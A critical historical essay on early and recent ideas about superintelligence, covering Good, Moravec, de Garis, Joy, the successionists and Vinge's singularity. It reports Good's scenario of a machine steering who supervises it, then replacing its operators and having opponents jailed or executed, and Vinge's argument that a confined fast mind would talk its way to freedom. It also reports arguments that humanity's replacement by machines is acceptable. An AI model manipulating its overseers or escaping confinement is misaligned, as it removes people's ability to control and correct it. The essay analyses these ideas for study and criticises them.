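A machine that could design a better one might also choose not to. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. That answers the objection for a selfish machine, but it makes the intelligence explosion depend even more on equipment, which somebody has to manufacture and deliver.

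### What the machine would be worth

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not support his paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He needed a separate reason to think the machine worth having, and he tried to estimate its monetary value.

Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". Simulating every neuron in a brain at $10 each might cost $100 billion, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than about a "millikeynes", or £100 million. By these figures, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending that much.

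But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. The size of the stakes therefore can't settle whether to build the machine without an estimate of the odds, which Good did not attempt. If a gain of one megakeynes has a 49 per cent chance and a loss of the same size has a 51 per cent chance, the expected result is a loss of 20,000 Keyneses, which is a reason to refuse the £100 million.

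Good did not name the danger that would otherwise destroy humanity, or explain why the machine had to come early. He wrote only that it would give people a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems "created by microbes and men". Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind. The Cold War is a plausible guess, because Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and later described the sentence as his words "during the Cold War".

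In the meantime, Good expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and computers working in very close partnership. This is intelligence amplification in the later sense of the term, but he saw it partly as a way to raise money, since impressive results by about 1980 would encourage large grants for the ultraintelligent machine itself. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but that forecast failed, as had his guess of 1978.

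### Docile enough

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it turns out to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out this condition, as Barrat complains.

The condition qualifies the promise that people can stop inventing, because it leaves them with the problem of controlling the machine and makes them rely on the machine for the solution. This is close to circular, since they need the machine's advice to control it but can trust that advice only if the machine is already on their side. A hostile machine could give instructions that only seemed to work, and people far less intelligent than the machine might not notice.

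On a more favourable reading, the first machine might be docile because its teachers brought it up well, while its successors, which it would design on principles nobody could guess, might not be. People could then use a docile machine to keep control of later ones. But the plan would still depend on making the first one docile, and Good gave no method for doing so. Vinge later objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool.

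### The association and the power switch

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association for dealing with the dangers. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that the effects would be so enormous, good or bad, that even a small chance of the machine's arriving soon made it "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Unlike the claim about survival, the proposal for an association makes sense whether the machine's effects would be good or bad, and however likely it is to arrive soon.

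Some people thought they could protect themselves by switching off the power. Turing had mentioned this idea in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) lists those remarks and Good's paper among the origins of the idea of artificial superintelligence. Good thought the switch might fail because of the people in charge of it. In the passage that Muehlhauser reprints, the machine first recommends its own operators, selecting older men who are not worried about losing their jobs, and recommends good pay for them. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

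At the start of this story the machine only gives advice that suits the people who receive it. It does not need to use force or touch the switch. People could block this first move by refusing any advice about who supervises the machine. But a clever adviser can influence appointments indirectly, for example through advice about budgets or retirement ages, and somebody would have to recognise its purpose. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. He had started from roughly the same position in 1959, but he now had an argument for why physical control would not be enough.

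Good was less alarmed by the worst outcome than this suggests. If machines replaced people and were not conscious, he wrote, there would be "only a zombie world", complex but pointless, with a utility of zero. He thought this preferable to societies in which a few lived in luxury and most in misery, because their utility was negative. The argument applies only to such societies, so it gives no reason to accept extinction in place of a tolerable one. It also depends on the machines feeling nothing, and in both 1962 and 1965 Good had taken seriously the possibility that they could feel pain.

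In 1982 Good considered how to make a machine ethical. He observed that philosophical problems were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years, and asked whether people had to solve them before designing an adequate ethical machine. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, he thought that building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems "cannot be ruled out".

This has the same difficulty as asking the machine how to control it. Nobody can use the machine's answer to make it ethical until it has given one, so something else has to ensure that it answers honestly and does no harm in the meantime. People would also have trouble checking the answer, since philosophers have disagreed about ethics for 2,500 years and may well disagree about the machine's solution. A safe machine might still help them by finding arguments they had missed. Good's suggestion therefore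 makes more sense as a use for a machine that is already under control than as a way to bring one under control.

### The note of 1998

The IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. He submitted a playful autobiographical note, written in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Virginia, where Good had spent the last four decades of his life, and asked Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, about the intelligence explosion. She remembered that Good had changed his mind and later gave Barrat a copy of the note.

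In the note, Good replaced "survival" with "extinction". He wrote that international competition would keep people from stopping the machines from taking over, and added that people are lemmings. He had apparently stopped seeing rivalry between countries as a problem the machines might solve. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines joining together and perhaps bringing about a world government, and in 1970 he had discussed a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation.

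Competition explains why each country might keep building even if all of them would prefer to stop. Good didn't explain why the machines would wipe people out after taking over, and competition alone doesn't account for it. One possible connection is that a country rushing to be first has less time to give its machine the aim of serving human beings.

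## Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis: machines as humanity's successors

Good warned that ultraintelligent machines would probably mean extinction. Ten years earlier, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued that people should build such machines even though they would displace humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), he looked forward to a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Hugo de Garis, who spent the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain, also thought building such machines was a magnificent goal, but he expected a war over it that would kill billions.

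### A computer as powerful as a brain

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because researchers understood it better than the rest of the brain and had written vision programs that did much the same work. Moravec (1989) gives the calculation in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries about ten signals a second about spots, lines or motion in its patch of the image. A program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so the retina does the work of 10^6 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The whole brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and takes up 100,000 times the space. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and got 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

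He then plotted the cost of computing since 1900 and found that it fell a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer in forty. The compromise factor has a limited effect on these dates. Using the number of neurons alone would have given a trillion instructions a second, and using volume alone 100 trillion, a hundredfold difference that amounts to about 13 years at his rate of progress.

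He revised the estimate several times, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts.

| Date of estimate | Method | Operations a second | When people could have the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up 10,000 times | 10 trillion | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
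| Late 1990s | Retina, scaled up 100,000 times | 100 trillion | About 2030, for $1,000 |

The hardware forecasts from the 1980s were largely accurate and, if anything, too cautious. In 2004 Virginia Tech got more than 10 trillion operations a second out of 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. By 2020 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do as much.

But the Virginia Tech machine was not intelligent, because nobody had the software. Moravec expected the software to come fastest from robotics, which would repeat the evolution of animals by adding one ability at a time. He predicted robots that could repair cars and clean bathrooms by about 2010, but they had not arrived by then. His estimate is of when the hardware will stop being the obstacle, and Vinge used it that way.

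### Growing fast enough to survive

Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competing with humans. But in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he argued that people have "very little choice" about rushing to build them if human culture is to remain viable. Sooner or later, he wrote, a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth, the sun will expand, or something worse will happen. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture can cope with bigger disasters, which are rarer, so a culture that grows quickly enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

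The mathematics behind this is sound. If a culture has a 1 per cent chance of destruction every century, its chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 0.004 per cent. Over unlimited time, the chance falls to zero. But if growth halves the risk each century, the risks are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, which add up to only 2 per cent, and the culture has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risks are 1 per cent, 1/2 per cent, 1/3 per cent, 1/4 per cent and so on, their total grows without limit, and the culture eventually perishes.

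This is a good reason for a culture to keep growing, but it doesn't mean the culture must build its own rivals. People can prepare for several of Moravec's disasters without going that far. NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, and vaccines work against many viruses. The sun will not expand for billions of years, so its expansion is no reason to hurry.

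Whether to hurry depends on how the danger from the machines compares with the dangers they would remove. Suppose machines built now would have a 10 per cent chance of wiping people out, but would end all other risks of extinction if they turned out well. Suppose those other risks come to 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting ten years then adds a risk of about 1 per cent, so it is worthwhile if safety research in that time can bring the machines' own risk below about 9.1 per cent. If the other risks are one in a million a year, which is closer to the danger from asteroids, almost any improvement in safety justifies the wait. The case for haste is strongest when some other technology is about to become very dangerous, which is why Yudkowsky later wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology.

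Moravec would not have made this calculation, because he did not consider the machines' victory a loss. For him, his culture had to survive, and he thought it could do so without people. The disaster argument therefore depends on a second argument, that the machines would be humanity's descendants.

### Mind children

According to Moravec, people inherit both genes and culture, and culture now evolves much faster. Culture still needs human beings to carry it, but he thought it would stop needing them once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Human DNA would then "find itself out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover, a phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals and that organic molecules later replaced them.

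In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec told the science-fiction writer Charles Platt how this might happen. In Platt's article, *Superhumanism*, robots run every company by about 2040, and people live on a tax that the companies pay. Some companies move their research into space, where materials are plentiful and there are no regulations. One goes out of business and leaves its robots unsupervised, as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The robots compete, improve and spread until they want the Earth as well. Moravec thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". He rejected the word "demise" because he saw the robots as "a continuation of us", who would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does.

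Children are a poor comparison in one important respect. Parents die whether or not they have children, and their children do not usually cause their deaths, but Moravec's robots would displace people who could otherwise have gone on living, along with those people's children and grandchildren.

He also expected the robots to keep many human priorities, because they would start from human programming. But in his own story, robots in space compete for matter and energy with nobody supervising them, so the best competitors spread. A robot that spends resources on looking after people, or on music, is at a disadvantage, so those priorities might not last. He expected the robots to be curious about people as their ancestors, much as people are curious about how life on Earth began, and he thought they could simulate human civilisation in full using very little of their resources. But they could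 be curious about their ancestors without sharing human priorities, and could study human history without keeping any people alive.

Moravec did offer people a way to join the machines, because he did not want to spend a long life "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. A robot surgeon would simulate a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, removing each layer as it went, until the mind was running on a machine. If the patient survives this, he has not been replaced, so the argument for accepting replacement is needed only for people who refuse the procedure or never get the chance to have it.

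The survival of culture gives those people some reason to accept their replacement if they value science or art for its own sake. But most people value their culture at least partly because they and their children live in it. The machines could store every symphony and never play one, which would preserve the information but lose much of what people cared about. Even someone who cares a great deal about the information would have to weigh it against the lives of billions of people, most of whom had not agreed to the exchange.

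Moravec told Platt that nobody would impose anything on anyone, because people would be free to choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, and later a cleverer one. But somebody who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to the end of the human race, and a neighbour who refuses to buy one faces the same outcome. Moravec also compared himself and his colleagues to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and if they have that little influence, buyers don't have much of a choice either.

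The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific". The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* groups Moravec with the "extinctionists" and quotes his complaint that he has insistent drives he can never fully satisfy. These critics were reacting to Moravec's conclusion more than answering his argument, though such an unwelcome conclusion is a fair reason to examine the premises closely.

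Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the phrase "mind-children" in *Scientific American*. Minsky (1994) answered the question in his title, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, with "Yes, but they will be our children." He started from the limits of human bodies and brains. Experiments suggested that people can memorise at most about two bits a second, so someone who learned twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. He proposed that people replace their brains part by part, eventually with machinery that could think a million times faster, so that half a minute would seem like a year.

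Minsky saw no sense in talking about "us" and "them", which is reasonable for his proposal because the people themselves become the machines. That is much closer to intelligence amplification than to Moravec's runaway robots. But Minsky also complained that traditional ethics treats individuals as though they were the only things of value, when cultures and sciences matter too. He concluded that people owe their minds to every creature that took part in evolution and must make sure that all this work does not end in "meaningless waste". If people do owe those creatures a debt, they could presumably also repay it by surviving, so the debt is an odd reason to build robots in particular.

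### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis called his machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and used the word in the title of an essay he wrote in May 1989, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). In a 2008 paper, he estimated that the brain processes 10^16 bits a second, based on 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each and 10 bits a second per connection. A machine the size of an asteroid, storing one bit on each atom and switching it every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), could process 10^52 bits a second, a trillion trillion trillion times as much as a brain. He admitted that builders would still have to learn from neuroscience how to turn that processing into intelligence. He also expected memory to reach one bit per atom by 2020, which it did not.

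De Garis predicted that the question of whether to build artilects would dominate the politics of the twenty-first century, as the ownership of capital had dominated the twentieth. The Cosmists would want to build them, seeing the work as a scientific religion and the next step in evolution. The Terrans would refuse, because an artilect might come to see people as pests, and only never building one would reduce that risk to zero. A third group, the Cyborgs, would turn themselves into artilects by adding components to their brains. De Garis thought this would make matters worse, because even a grain of artificial brain matter would so far outperform the brain around it that Terrans would regard its owner as an artilect in disguise.

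De Garis argued that the Terrans would have to attack the Cosmists before artilects existed, because they could not win a war afterward. The Cosmists could foresee this and arm themselves. He expected the fighting late in the century and estimated that it would kill billions, which he called "gigadeath", by extending a curve of the death tolls from the Napoleonic Wars, the First World War and the Second World War.

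Three wars are a very weak basis for such a curve. The Terrans' motive is also weaker than de Garis made it. Killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people makes some sense, but the Terrans have much less to gain from starting a war if they foresee it killing billions. The war also requires a soft takeoff. In the book manuscript *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) conceded that people would not have time to divide into armies if machines went from the first signs of intelligence to runaway growth in less than about five years.

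He took both sides. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he wrote, but in public he was a Terran, because he wanted to raise the alarm while humanity could still choose. He said that he would be proud to die as the father of the artificial brain and horrified to be remembered as the father of gigadeath. He kept working because he thought human-level machines were decades away and that less capable ones would do a lot of good in the meantime. When he asked his audiences to vote, he expected about one in ten to be Cosmists and usually got something close to half. (People who go to a lecture on godlike machines are probably keener on them than most.)

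De Garis justified the risk of building artilects with a story. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago, when there are only single-celled creatures, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There will be no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis thought this would obviously be a tragedy, even though larger creatures went on to eat bacteria in enormous numbers. He argued that people who refuse to build artilects would be doing what the alien did, and that they are too stupid to know what the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth would be.

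The story is effective because the person judging it is one of the creatures that came later. But unlike people, bacteria have no plans and presumably do not mind being eaten. Bacteria also survived and are still extremely numerous, so the story is a better argument for a world with both artilects and people than for gambling with people's existence. And the alien's decision to stop evolution is permanent, as human extinction would be, while people who decline to build artilects this century leave the decision open for the next.

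De Garis also wrote that Cosmists would value one artilect at a trillion trillion human beings. His argument depends entirely on that figure, since anyone who accepts it will accept almost any risk, and he had no way to measure it. If artilects turned out to feel nothing, nobody would enjoy their music, and Good's "zombie world" would be the better description.

### Bill Joy's case for giving it up

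Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to human survival. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, but these technologies might need only knowledge, so a small group could use them. Their products could also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread everywhere. Joy had read Moravec and took his forecasts seriously, but drew the opposite conclusion. He doubted that someone who moved into a machine would still be the same person, or even human.

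Joy proposed relinquishment, by which he meant that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before most countries agreed to a ban in 1972. He wanted inspections to verify compliance and an oath by scientists not to work on weapons of mass destruction.

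In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He thought a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He did accept narrow bans, such as one on nanotechnology that can copy itself in the wild. The researchers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had forgotten about society. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable, until public opposition in Europe stopped much of it.

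Brown and Duguid's example weakens Kurzweil's argument at least as much as Joy's. If public opposition can stop a profitable technology, "inevitable" is too strong. Kurzweil's guidelines also need someone to enforce them, and a government with that power could enforce some bans too. The difficulty for Joy is that countries can cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Superhuman AI may be easier to police than germs as long as it requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but anyone can copy a trained system once somebody publishes it.

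### The successor view in 2025 and 2026

The idea now has adherents with much more influence over AI than Moravec had. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner in Silicon Valley for AI workers. According to one guest's paraphrase, the host told them that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their minds instead. Moravec also proposed uploading as a way for people to join the machines, and it assumes that the people at the table survive.

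Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defends succession. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. These four points support the claim that succession is coming, but not the claim that it is good. For the second claim, Sutton relied on Moravec's comparison, suggesting that people could think of the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

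The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit attacked the view in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), arguing that it spreads because losing control to AI is painful to contemplate and people feel better if they tell themselves the loss is noble or natural. That may well explain the view's appeal, but a comforting idea can still be correct, so the case against it has to rest on the value of what people would lose.

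In June 2025, Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, brought supporters together in San Francisco under the name "Worthy Successor", words Moravec (1993) had used in *The Age of Robots*. Faggella would hand the future only to machines that are conscious and can keep developing new kinds of value. Nobody yet has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so even someone who wants humanity to have a successor has a strong reason not to hurry.

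## Vernor Vinge's technological singularity, 1983 to 1993

Moravec looked forward to machines that would displace humanity. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, relied on Moravec's hardware forecasts and expected much the same event, which he called the technological singularity. The prospect made him nervous. He thought nobody could prevent it, though people might still influence how it began.

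### From von Neumann to *Omni*

The word "singularity" had already appeared in print in *John von Neumann* (1958), which Stanislaw Ulam wrote after his friend von Neumann died. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence, right after von Neumann's remark that humanity might lose interest in science, and did not mention intelligent machines in connection with either.

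Both mathematicians knew "essential singularity" well as a technical term. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero, where it behaves much more wildly than 1/z. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through positive numbers and shrinks to zero as z approaches through negative ones. If z can be complex, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often within any distance of the singularity, however small. This behavior fits unpredictability better than infinite speed, but one remembered sentence isn't enough to tell how far von Neumann meant the comparison to go.

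Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He reasoned that if people ever created a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impetus would soon no longer come from them. He thought von Neumann had also expected the future to become unknowable, but Vinge expected this fundamentally because technology would create something smarter than people.

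In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called his 900-word piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* his first "fling" at the subject in print. In the piece, he compared the singularity to a black hole and wrote that it already haunted a number of science-fiction writers, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He argued that a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

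Vinge knew the problem from his own work. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!", a story he published in 1966, is a chimpanzee whose intelligence has been raised to the human level. A writer can portray that character, but not a person whose intelligence has been raised by the same amount. In later fiction he avoided the problem by inventing a "Slow Zone", where technical progress stops after a few hundred years and people stay recognisable.

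But the writers' trouble is only weak evidence about the real future. A novelist has to supply motives, conversation and daily life, so a few incomprehensible characters can ruin a book. A forecaster may only want to know whether people will survive, which can be answerable even if the future is far too strange for a novel.

### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge set out the whole idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

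Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Researchers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman being. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on its steady improvement. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from being open-ended, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

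Vinge described an August 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where participants disagreed about how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate of a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, the smaller gap would close in 2012 and the larger one in about 2059. Uncertainty about the brain alone thus spanned more years than Vinge's whole range of dates.

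Vinge thought the larger gap would do more than cause a delay. He expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s if nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving some very powerful machines but nothing that would ever wake up.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge thought Good's intelligence explosion captured the essence of the runaway, and he added an argument for why it would be quick. Natural selection tests each change on living creatures, which takes generations. People can simulate "what if" in their heads and discard bad ideas, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run these simulations at much higher speeds should leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He wrote that developments people expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.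 The final step might surprise even the researchers who took it, because their earlier models had all been "catatonic" and they had only been adjusting some parameters.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a person's but runs much faster. A strongly superhuman mind is better in some deeper way, which he found hard to describe. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

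Vinge's example of the dog shows a gap in his argument about speed. Faster simulation gives weak superhumanity, but his claim that prediction fails depends mostly on the strong kind. A person who thought a million times faster would soon know far more than anyone else, but could presumably explain much of it. Vinge had to assume that fast minds would work out how to build better ones, and the dog example suggests that speed alone might not be enough for that.

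Vinge guessed that strong superhumanity would involve minds that could communicate far faster than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. It would then be unclear where one self ended and another began, and he thought the result would be too different to fit ideas of good and evil that assume separate, lasting minds. Even immortality would be a problem, because a mind that never grew would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been.

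### Why nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Laws against these advances would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

This explains well why automation continues, but it is less convincing about the last step. Vinge also thought that nobody could control a superhuman machine. If so, building one first gives a country no advantage over its rivals, and a government that believed him would have no competitive reason to hurry. Competition leads to disaster only if governments underestimate the danger or can't tell which advance will produce such a machine. The second is plausible, since Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise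 its own makers. But governments could allow for this by agreeing to stop well short of the danger. Vinge did not discuss how they might do so, or whether a ban that delayed the machine by a few decades would be worthwhile even if it eventually failed.

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in 1986 that people could physically confine such machines or bind them with strict rules while examining their results. Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical", even for a weakly superhuman mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited access to data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. While a master spent a minute reading a message, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer helpful advice that incidentally led to freedom.

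Speed does not give the prisoner the information needed to escape, though, and the masters could refuse any advice they didn't fully understand, or even limit the machine to answering yes or no. Each precaution would make the machine less useful, so Vinge's objection to rules applies to confinement as well. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. His doubts about both methods therefore depend on competition, because a safe machine would not need to outperform an unsafe one if governments could enforce a limit on everybody.

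If people could neither prevent nor confine the machines, Vinge thought the outcome might be "pretty bad". Extinction was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening possibility. Human-level minds might still be useful as components of larger ones. Some might only process signals, and others might seem very human but be so dedicated to their work that people would now consider them mentally ill. He took a little hope from a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered Good proposing, which was to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He could not find the source and admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what the superior gains by following it.

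### A second path

Most of the paper is forecast and warning. Vinge confessed that for all his optimism, he would sometimes be more comfortable a thousand years away from these events than twenty. But he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can start, and thought people still had some freedom to choose the initial conditions. His one practical proposal was to take intelligence amplification as seriously as AI. He meant people and computers thinking together, not an independent problem-solver like Ashby's. He did not want less money for AI research. He suggested that researchers should:

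- design programs that let a person's intuition guide a computer through problems people usually give to machines alone
- combine computer graphics with human taste to make art
- let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments
- free computer users from having to sit at one desk
- build decision-support systems that take guidance from their users as well as advising them
- use local networks to make a group more effective than its members, and think of the group as a "combination organism"
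- treat the worldwide Internet as a joint tool of people and machines
- connect computers to nerves, at first in artificial limbs and later in the brain, where even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims
- give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

Vinge thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the Singularity first. Several of the projects soon became ordinary. Smartphones let people use computers away from their desks, and in 1998 the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little, so in chess, amplification was only a stage on the way to machines that play better alone.

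Vinge had expected amplifying human intelligence to be the easier way to reach superintelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. But the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. He noted that a link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but would require an enormous web of electrodes in exactly the right places. Adding such a link without giving up any existing pathway in the brain would be far harder.

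Vinge had also hoped to find a clearly safer approach, but admitted that he hadn't. He was sure only that people should consider these projects and that they might provide more options. An early reader had warned him that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a mind built from scratch might be much kinder.

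He returned to the problem in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He still thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile. He also still favoured amplification, now because it might help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. To reduce the danger of an elite, he wanted much more research done in public and as many people as possible to benefit from it. That would spread the power more widely, but it would not remove the competitiveness.

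### Is the future really unknowable?

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did so in 1998, but Good, Moravec and Minsky, who were among those invited, did not. Vinge replied to each commenter, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

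In earlier conversations, Vinge had mostly met doubts that machines could ever equal people. These critics more often attacked his claim that nobody could know what would happen once they did. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point."

Bostrom replied that people who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well, because they could not anticipate the results of anything they did. This is a serious problem for Vinge, whose avalanche comparison makes sense only if people can foresee at least roughly where a push will lead. Bostrom thought they could, because people would create the first superintelligence and so should be able to influence its values, and it would then shape the world to suit those values. That makes prediction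 possible only if its makers succeed in giving it the values they intend, and he acknowledged that they might fail.

Hanson attacked the comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, a handicap people don't have. A creature with general reasoning might understand a much greater mind in outline, even if it took a long time. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that some predictions about a superintelligence don't require any understanding of its mind. It presumably can't send signals faster than light, and there are computing problems that no machine can solve efficiently.

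Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found goals no intelligence could reach, and admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it produced would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." Intuitively, he still favoured the stronger version of his position, but he now found it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while the unconscious parts supplied extraordinarily good intuition. He also agreed that people should speculate about such minds, and wrote that doing so was "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft.

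The reduced claim is much easier to defend, but it describes a future that gets harder to foresee, as it did for people before the industrial revolution, rather than a point beyond which prediction fails. Vinge did not hold to this claim consistently. In a 2008 interview that David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge placed himself more strongly than most people on the side of "not being able to see beyond", and repeated his goldfish comparison. Yet when Hanson wrote an article on the economics of a world after the Singularity, Vinge praised its "spectacular insights".

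Vinge told another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that the greatest weakness of the name "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", but thought people might associate it with religion.

### Would it be sudden?

After Vinge's replies, Hanson decided that the central issue was timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might create superhuman minds and an unimaginable world within a billion years. Vinge expected such minds within decades and such a world within a few years after that, and Hanson could find no analysis to justify this much shorter timescale.

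He took Vinge's argument about simulation to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and tested this against economic history. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, though human brains ran no faster. Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the growth rate. Together these facts show that processor speed alone is a poor guide to growth, though they don't rule out a sudden change once machines can do everything that researchers do.

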